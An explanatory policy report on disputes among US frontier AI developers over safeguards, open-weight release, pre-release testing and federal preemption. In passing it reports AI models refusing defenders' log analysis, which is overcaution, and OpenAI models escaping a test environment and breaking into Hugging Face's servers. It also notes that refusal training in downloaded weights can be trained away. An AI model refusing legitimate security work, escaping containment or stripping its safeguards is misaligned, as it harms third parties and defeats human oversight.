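# Where frontier AI developers disagree on safeguards, open-weight release and federal regulation

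## The companies and the three disputes

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. During 2026 these five, along with Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in public and lobbied in private over three questions: which safeguards a powerful model needs, whether a developer should publish the model itself for anyone to download, and what the US federal government should require of developers or forbid them to do.

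Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

### Models, weights and safeguards

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's output. One recent model has 816 billion weights, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model or change it by training it further.

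The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or its partners' servers and sells access to the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but that term comes from ordinary software and fits only loosely. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains, developers can publish weights without the full training code or data, so users can run and alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

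Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering for misuse, monitoring accounts, restricting access to the riskiest functions, and securing the weights against theft. Some are built into the model and others are applied outside it. This difference matters once the weights are public, because the developer can't enforce the external safeguards on copies that other people run.

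Suppose a user asks a hosted chatbot for software that would lock a hospital's files for ransom. A separate program on the company's servers, the filter, checks the request and blocks it. The company can also close the account and quickly tighten the filter. Now suppose the same person downloads the model's weights and runs them at home, where the company does not see what the person does with them (Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open works on an Apple desktop computer). The weights do not include the filter, and if the developer offers one as a separate download, the user can leave it off. The weights do retain the effects of refusal training, but the user can gradually remove these with more training.

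The two sides agree on most of these mechanics. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 company statement that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to open-weight models and that no one can withdraw weights after release. The same month, companies defending open weights conceded in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) that developers lose control of weights once they release them. The two sides disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more as a result.

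Filters on closed models can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so the company used open models that it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

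Developers usually set out their safeguards in a safety framework, a published policy on which abilities require which protections. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, in areas such as cyberattack or biology, at which a model needs stronger protection. In pre-release testing, the developer or an outside examiner checks whether a model has reached a threshold.

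Even when a developer keeps its model's weights secret, others can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They send the stronger model a great many questions and train their own model on the questions and answers, which takes a fraction of the computing power otherwise needed. Developers routinely distill their own models. The dispute is over companies, mostly Chinese, that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse of distilling their models without permission.

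### The companies

What each company sells, and what it does with its best model:

- Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, and its strongest are closed.
- OpenAI sells ChatGPT and access to its GPT-6 models. It offers mostly closed models, and its strongest are closed.
- Google sells its Gemini models alongside search, advertising and cloud computing. It too keeps its strongest models closed, though it publishes some others.
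- Meta, which lives on advertising, does both. It released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 and kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed, as described in TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok chatbot. SpaceX has since folded it into its own AI unit, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), and the unit also goes by the name SpaceXAI. It does not appear to have published the weights of Grok 4.6, the flagship it released in August, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) covered.
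- Microsoft sells software and cloud computing. It has a long partnership with OpenAI, whose best models are closed, and more recently AI tools of its own, but open models also bring customers to its cloud.
- Nvidia sells the chips on which most of the industry runs. Its main business is hardware, and every additional model, open or closed, can add to demand for it.

Pressure on this group comes from outside the United States, chiefly from Chinese companies that publish the weights of strong models. DeepSeek startled the industry in 2025 with an open model that rivalled American ones. In the summer of 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Kimi K3, which performs close to American frontier models, set off the July dispute over open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The French company Mistral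 has released Large 4, a trillion-parameter open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones.

### What exactly is in dispute

The companies agree on minimum safeguards, at least on paper. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord on internal monitoring teams, independent outside assessments and board committees to receive the audit reports. The accord is voluntary, though the White House called it "morally binding", according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). It does not settle which dangers count, how much protection each requires, or whether anyone can enforce it. The signers named cyberattack, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorised access to technical systems. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint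 for federal law, would also have developers evaluate loss of human control and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems.

The dispute over open weights is limited to the most capable models. Developers disagree about whether they should have to pass safety tests before publishing such a model, and whether the US government should restrict the Chinese ones that American businesses already use. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed, as its AI chief Alexandr Wang has acknowledged.

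Much of the argument over the federal role concerns one small office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the Commerce Department. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under an executive order of President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and removed "safety" from its title and mission, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* recounted. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the office's parent agency, NIST, now lists it on its website as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST still uses the older abbreviation on the website in the title of the office's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and OpenAI uses it in its proposals.

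CAISI works by voluntary agreement. In May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the office evaluate models before release. NIST does not list the legal power to block a release among the office's duties. OpenAI wants to make the tests compulsory for the most capable models once the office has the staff and equipment, but to leave the decision to release with the developer. Axios reports in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) that Anthropic has proposed a regulator to screen advanced models before release, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

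California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier safety laws, and several companies want preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Suppose Congress gave developers fifteen days to report a serious incident, and one state required a report within three days but another allowed thirty. Full preemption would override both state rules, while floor preemption would override only the thirty-day rule and keep the stricter three-day rule.

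Congress is still debating the wording. The FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would bar states from imposing new requirements on those developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal requirements a minimum that states could exceed. Obernolte had not endorsed her changes at the start of December.

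### Why the camps do not line up

Companies that sell mostly closed models split in July 2026 over the letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it within days of its publication, while Anthropic declined.

The companies divide differently over testing and chip exports. OpenAI and Anthropic both want the law to require evaluation of the most capable models before release. They also both want tighter controls on the export of advanced chips. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, signed the same letter as OpenAI, but he has argued that no company should ask the government for more AI regulation, and he has clashed with Amodei over chip exports.

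### How to tell what a company wants

A signature is easy to give, and it is only one sort of evidence of a company's position. Companies also show their positions through the bills they endorse or oppose, the money they spend on lobbying and elections, and the models they publish or hold back.

Public statements are the easiest evidence to collect, but they go out of date the fastest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulation of powerful models. By mid-2025 he had softened that position, and in September 2026 he said it might be time to slow AI development down. The New York Times traced these changes in a guide to the factions, which Business Standard republished as *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*.

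A company's position on a bill is better evidence of its views than a general statement, because a bill's text is specific. Any company can say that it supports a national standard, but to choose between the July version of the FRONTIER Act's clause on state law and Trahan's rewrite, it has to decide which state laws should survive. Companies can, however, leave opposition to trade groups. When Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for a veto, and no member had to do so under its own name. Lawsuits are also evidence of a company's position. Musk has long argued for proactive regulation of AI, yet xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

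Political spending shows how much a company or its owner cares about an outcome, but often not which outcome. Musk spent heavily to elect Trump, whose administration opposes most state AI laws, but he also runs a rocket company and a car company, which gave him other reasons to want a friendly administration. Lobbying is even harder to interpret because most of it happens in private. While Altman was voicing support for open source in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were raising concerns about Chinese open models with officials in Washington, according to a New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express, that cited five unnamed people close to the discussions. Even if they are right, the public and private positions can both be sincere, because a company may oppose a ban on open weights and still ask for compulsory tests that would make some open models harder to publish.

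Publishing weights is the only act on this list that a company cannot reverse, so it is good evidence of the company's position. Withholding them is more ambiguous. Wang gave both security and performance as reasons for keeping Meta's best technology closed, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered. Sometimes the company has no choice. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models went offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026 because the government had imposed export controls.

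### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Biden administration sets up the AI Safety Institute, later CAISI | Investing News Network |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Broadband Breakfast |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | Broadband Breakfast |
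| February 2026 | The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of Claude | Axios |
| 2 June 2026 | OpenAI proposes compulsory federal testing without a release veto | OpenAI |
| Summer 2026 | Export controls force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline | Axios |
| 24 July 2026 | Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publish the open-weights letter | Microsoft |
| September 2026 | Leaders of six companies sign the White House accord | Indian Defense News |
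| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of the next Congress | Lau and colleagues |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan proposes floor preemption for the FRONTIER Act | Broadband Breakfast |

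## Anthropic: mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model

Anthropic wants the law to require safety tests for every AI model above a certain level of capability, whether the developer publishes the weights or keeps them private. Dario Amodei explained why in a statement Anthropic released on 27 July 2026, three days after the open-weights letter. Press reports suggested that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban.

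### Two fears and three demands

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they act against their developers' intentions. He had described both fears six months earlier in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

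Amodei thinks a ban on Chinese open weights would help with neither concern. A Chinese lab could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to the army and the security ministry, so the main fear remains whether or not Chinese companies publish other models. On misuse, he thinks open weights may well be riskier than closed models, but a ban would bind only American businesses, and the people who want to build weapons "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but wrote that this had never been his goal.

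He asked for three other measures. The first is for the US to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. His argument rests on scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. Because China makes few advanced chips, he argues, it can't build stronger models than the US without American chips. The second is for the government to deter large-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies get more out of the chips they have and, by his estimate, can bring them within a few months of the American frontier. Both measures are mainly meant to keep China from overtaking the US. The third is mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, to guard against misuse and misalignment.

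Amodei's argument against the ban also counts against a testing law that binds only American developers. If a Chinese company publishes a dangerous model untested, an attacker can download it regardless of what Congress requires of Anthropic or Meta. Amodei accepts this, writing that testing "would need to be global" and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation is possible on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. That is plausible for an engineered pandemic, which would spread across borders, but less so for cyberattack, a capability that governments want for themselves.

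Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, describes a slower route, in which democracies would form a coalition, share chips and safety rules among themselves, and admit other countries that met their standards. That would give China a reason to accept tests eventually, but the coalition would probably take years to build, and Amodei expects biological risks from AI soon. In the meantime, he relies on chip controls to hold back models that US law can't reach. The objection that testing must be global therefore still applies to any Chinese model that becomes dangerous despite the controls.

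### What he accepts in the industry letter

Amodei agreed with much of the open-weights letter. He accepted that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He also agreed that targeted legal and commercial rules are the right way to deal with distillation.

He disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In both cases he thought the opposite at least as likely.

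He based his argument about safeguards on the control that developers lose when they publish a model's weights. He saw some hope in research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open-weight models safer.

His argument about attackers and defenders is based on biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The example is strong for biology but does not easily apply to software, where a model that finds a security flaw can also help the owner fix it.

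Amodei wants rigorous pre-release testing to settle such questions, but it can settle only part of them. Examiners can measure how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen, or whether it can break into a network. They can't determine before release whether defenders as a whole will gain more than attackers once the weights are public, because that depends on how quickly hospitals and software companies respond.

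### From transparency to testing

Anthropic used to ask for much less. In the June essay, Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 the company already expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Detailed rules might have missed the real risks. Under Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, he wrote, requirements that turned out to matter little could consume 95 per cent of the compliance effort. Such mistakes are harder to fix in a law than in a company's policy.

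In 2025 Anthropic backed transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. It supported SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, then SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026, and it argued for a similar federal standard. The plan was to collect evidence first and write narrower, stricter rules once the risks were clearer.

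Amodei now considers them clear enough, chiefly because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company page with the same title as the essay, the model found thousands of severe software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company concluded that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

The change is consistent with the plan, but the evidence for it was uneven. The evidence from Mythos Preview concerns cyberattacks and comes from the company that made the model. On biological weapons and loss of control, the essay offered a forecast that the risks might soon follow. Within weeks, the Hugging Face break-in gave some support to the forecast about loss of control.

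### The June proposal for a regulator

Amodei compared AI models to aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. Anthropic gave the details the same month in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026).

The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and that have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. They would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

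Developers would run their own tests and engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the company's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and publish a review. Because companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random. A government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself.

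Anthropic's proposal includes a release veto, presented as a set of options. An agency could act if a developer skipped the required reports, if an evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying more models until the problem was fixed or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk, or require it to sue for every remedy.

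The framework is weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests, because a developer would not need approval before each release, whereas the FAA must certify an aircraft type before airlines may fly passengers in it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Amodei's plan as an agency that could block a release "from Day 1". That description fits the essay better than the framework, where Anthropic wrote that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach.

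Anthropic asked Congress not to override state law unless it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the framework. Even then, Anthropic wanted the override to cover only specific functions, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and wanted companies that complied with the federal rules to remain liable under state law.

The thresholds also fall short of Amodei's promise to test every sufficiently capable model. A company that built a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by distillation, and published the weights would escape the rules if its revenue and research budget were small enough. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed to build dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities may eventually make sense.

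### Regulatory capture and the "DMV for AI"

The same thresholds are Anthropic's main defence against the charge of regulatory capture, which here means using safety rules to shut out competitors. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of stirring up fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes an exchange between Sacks and Amodei on X in August. Sacks compared the proposed agency to a Department of Motor Vehicles, the type of state office that licenses drivers. He predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and a handicap against China, which would not adopt the same constraints.

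Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. The framework does exempt startups. Kahn agreed with his general point, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food-safety rules, but he granted that big chains probably find it easier to comply.

The reply is less convincing for large companies that publish weights, such as Meta. The framework's test is based on the risk that remains after safeguards. A closed developer can count its filters and account monitoring as safeguards, but an open-weight developer can count only protections that still work after the weights are downloaded. The same model could therefore pass the test if it is closed and fail if it is open. That may reflect a real difference in danger, and it would also help Anthropic's business. Amodei told his critics that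 he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models", but the framework has no separate provision for them.

Sacks also argued that AI is too powerful to centralise. Amodei agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running models takes so much computing power. But he thinks open weights are only a partial remedy, since their users need computing power too.

The framework would largely avoid queues, because developers would not have to wait for permission. A stricter regulator like the one Amodei described in the essay might well create them, and neither document sets a deadline for finishing a test. Amodei's answer on China is again chip controls, which he expects to preserve an American lead large enough for companies to be careful. Critics reply that cutting off chips mainly helps China's own chip industry grow, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei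 doubles down on open-weight risk stance* noted. If the critics are right, Sacks's objection is much harder to answer.

### The draft bill and its revision

In October 2026 Anthropic faced the opposite complaint, that it was asking for too little. Politico published a draft bill that the company had circulated in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

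Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. The judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would override the California, New York and Illinois laws that Anthropic had supported, and it would bar state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim did think the bill's rules on company security were good. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

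Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft bill in a reply that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the bill did not contain everything Anthropic wanted and that its harm thresholds came from California law. Mowshowitz objected that the Hugging Face break-in would not have met those thresholds. He is probably right about the thresholds for blocking a model, but Cimino pointed out that the bill would require developers to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems.

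Cimino also promised to revise the clause on state law. In June Anthropic had said that federal law should override state law only if the federal regime was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. The October draft did not appear to meet that condition.

On 30 November Amodei published a stricter outline as a sequel to his September essay calling for slower AI progress. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the tests, and that federal law would set only minimum requirements, which states could exceed. If a model's abilities passed set limits without matching progress on safeguards, the government could block its training as well as its release. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors.

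These terms would meet the complaints about unlicensed evaluators and state law, if a bill keeps them. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, still thought them too weak and called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build such AI first.

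## OpenAI and Google: national standards for the most capable models

OpenAI, like Anthropic, wants federal law to require safety tests of the most capable models, but would not let the testing agency block a release. Google wants a new organisation, funded by the industry and supervised by the government, to run the tests. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, would eventually let such an organisation bar models that fail its tests from the American market.

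### OpenAI's June blueprint

The main proposal in OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026 is a compulsory evaluation by CAISI before public release. CAISI would measure a model's dangerous abilities, check how well its safeguards work and recommend changes. The developer would then decide whether to release the model. It would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded.

Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. An updated version of a tested model would need a new evaluation only if it crossed thresholds that the blueprint leaves policymakers to set.

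Before any of this starts, OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it hire technical staff quickly at competitive pay, and give it access to classified computing.

Evaluations before release would miss much of what a developer does with a model inside the company. OpenAI therefore also proposes that private assessors certified by CAISI periodically examine internal use, security and progress towards recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI describes in the blueprint as potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade. OpenAI concedes that policymakers have no reliable way to measure that progress yet, and wants CAISI to develop one with the companies.

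Each large developer would also hire an independent auditor every year to check that it was following the federal rules and its own safety framework. In a commentary on each provision published on 18 June, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that the developer would choose and pay the auditor, and that hardly any firms are qualified to do the audits. She suggested that government staff might do them sooner and more independently, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine.

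OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to secure unreleased weights, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents. Companies that broke the rules would face unspecified penalties and would remain liable for severe harm.

In June OpenAI limited incident reporting to deployed models. The Hugging Face break-in the following month happened during testing, so that rule might not have covered it. In September the company asked for a broader rule that would require developers to notify any organisation whose security their models bypassed during development or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* pointed out that OpenAI was asking for a legal duty to report the kind of incident it had just had.

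### Reverse federalism

OpenAI's plan for state law is called "reverse federalism". States would pass matching laws on frontier safety, and Congress would then turn their common content into a federal law that displaces state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". Until Congress acts, the matching laws would serve as a national standard in practice. They would be based on the California, New York and Illinois laws that Anthropic also supported. States could still regulate other matters, such as child protection and electricity.

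The phrase about the same risks could be read broadly. Suppose Congress requires audits and incident reports but no emergency procedures, and a state then requires developers to keep a tested method for shutting down an AI agent that escapes control. Loss of control is one of the risks in OpenAI's blueprint, so a court might strike down the state law even though no federal rule covered shutdown. The state law would be more likely to survive under the narrower override in Anthropic's June framework.

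In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz called the document a serious starting point but worried about this breadth. He argued that Congress might never legislate on AI again, in which case the states would have given up their power over frontier risks in return for modest transparency rules.

Timing is another problem. OpenAI wants federal law to preempt state law once the federal framework is "in place", but Congress can pass a law long before an agency can carry it out. Khan warned of a period when the state laws are gone and the federal tests do not yet work. California's law is already in force, with penalties, while the methods for measuring loss of control and recursive self-improvement do not exist. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying preemption until CAISI was ready, but OpenAI does not say in its blueprint whether it would accept that.

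### From voluntary access to mandatory rules

OpenAI used to offer the government much less in exchange for preemption. On 13 March 2025 Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, sent the White House proposals for the administration's AI Action Plan. The proposals would have given companies relief from state rules if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). The submission called proposed state laws "overly burdensome" and federal participation "purely voluntary", as quoted in Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules*.

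The proposal offered no national framework to replace the state laws. The Verge Today (2025) reported that Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a libertarian think tank, said it confused him. Ball preferred the June 2026 blueprint. In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, he called it reasonable because a civilian agency that did most of its testing outside classified settings would be less likely to become a licensing authority.

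By then OpenAI was offering binding duties in return for preemption, but it still wanted to limit what states did in the meantime. On 15 July Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, urged states to keep to a shared core of published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He warned against "mission creep", meaning states managing national security risks or conducting highly technical reviews. He argued that federal experts would do this better because they have classified information and closer contact with the companies. He is probably right about the expertise, but no federal law required such reviews at the time, so a state that followed his advice would have left them to voluntary arrangements.

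OpenAI went further on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do and asked Congress to pass it before adjourning. He also endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and screening synthetic DNA orders.

The bill on assessors is in tension with the July warning because it would let California decide who is qualified to make technical assessments. Lehane wrote that OpenAI still preferred a federal system but that California could help establish the rules until Congress acted. He also wrote that the states' requirements should remain open to change even after the states agree on them, a looser view than he took in July.

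OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills. Lehane did not say which, but he attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". He cited the abilities of Astra, a new OpenAI model, and company research in which AI agents performed some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. The reason is plausible, though both pieces of evidence come from OpenAI. The Hugging Face break-in had also happened since the July post, and the new notification rule closely fits it, though Lehane did not mention it by name.

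The endorsements are fairly weak evidence of what OpenAI will accept. All four bills had passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature. In Congress, where the wording could still change, Lehane wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" but did not endorse a particular bill.

The Next Web article made a different criticism, that a large developer already does everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. Lehane answers that the rules should apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Khan thought this depended on where the threshold sits and who pays for the tests and audits, which the blueprint doesn't specify. A startup that crossed the threshold would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

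### Why OpenAI separates open weights from frontier rules

OpenAI does not want frontier safety policy to become "open-weights policy by another name", as Lehane put it in September. He argued that most open-weight models compete on cost, control and speed and are less capable than frontier models, so there is no reason for rules about the most dangerous abilities to cover them. Open-weight models are also useful for cyberdefence and for customers who need to keep their data on their own systems or in their own country. OpenAI had signed the July letter on open weights, and Lehane repeated that America needs both open and closed models.

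The separation is easy to maintain while open-weight models stay well behind the best closed ones, but Lehane expected open models to get closer to the frontier and spread widely. If a developer wanted to publish the weights of a model above the threshold, the blueprint's evaluation would presumably apply, since it covers any public release. The incident rules would work less well. Khan observed that a developer could not report incidents on copies that other people run, and the blueprint offers no substitute for such reports.

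OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, a provision that would affect open-weight models more directly. It could keep some Chinese models out of government offices, though American businesses could still use them.

### Google's standards body

In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, for the most advanced models. Industry would fund the organization, a federal agency would supervise it, and independent and industry representatives would govern it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. For chatbots and other widely used applications below the frontier, Google sees no need for new federal regimes that duplicate or conflict with existing law.

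On 14 July Hassabis published a more detailed plan under his own name, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes a new body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would probably provide most of the funding.

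A model would count as frontier if it scored above set thresholds on the body's benchmarks. Unlike the counts of training operations in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework, this test would catch a dangerous model trained with little computing power. But someone would have to run the benchmarks first, and a small developer might not know or admit that its model qualified.

At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for cyber and biological dangers, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. It would consult developers when writing the first tests, and later build its own secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The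 body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis would apply these standards to both open and closed models, regardless of where they came from. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said that dangerous cyber abilities, and more serious biological and nuclear ones, could appear in open-source models within 18 months. His rule would not stop an attacker from downloading a model that was kept off the American market, which is the same weakness Amodei found in a ban on Chinese weights. Kahn (2026) noted in *A FINRA for AI?* that the rule also would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own military.

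Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan. David Sacks, who had mocked Amodei's proposed agency as a DMV, thought an industry body would be better than direct government regulation. Kahn also cited a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering such a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA.

FINRA's record is a reason for caution. It gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but labelled none in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. A former FINRA enforcement chief said that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay fines than to comply. An AI body that depended on a handful of companies for funding might be similarly lenient, though Hassabis told Axios he wanted a board with an independent majority, which would reduce the risk.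 Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who runs the safety organisation LawZero, asked for a precise timetable for moving from voluntary to mandatory review. Hassabis wrote only that the change "could quickly follow" once the tests worked.

Google started from much the same position as OpenAI. In 2025 it asked the administration to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", TechTarget reported. Hassabis's paper does not mention state law, preemption or liability, so it leaves open whether his standards body would replace the state laws or work alongside them.

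Hassabis and OpenAI disagree most clearly over who decides on a model's release. Hassabis would start with a voluntary system that is weaker than OpenAI's, but end with a test that models have to pass. Axios reported in July that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted bodies able to limit access to dangerous models. OpenAI's blueprint does not fit that description, but Altman has separately proposed an international forum that does. The forum would offer advanced AI to the countries and companies that follow its rules.

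### Testing without a veto

OpenAI's case for leaving the decision with the developer rests partly on speed. In July Lehane argued that governments and operators of critical infrastructure need the most capable models quickly to stay ahead of attackers. A slow regulator could delay their access. The blueprint adds that good evaluation needs many sources of expertise, which a single gatekeeper would lack, and that developers should be able to keep releasing models in stages.

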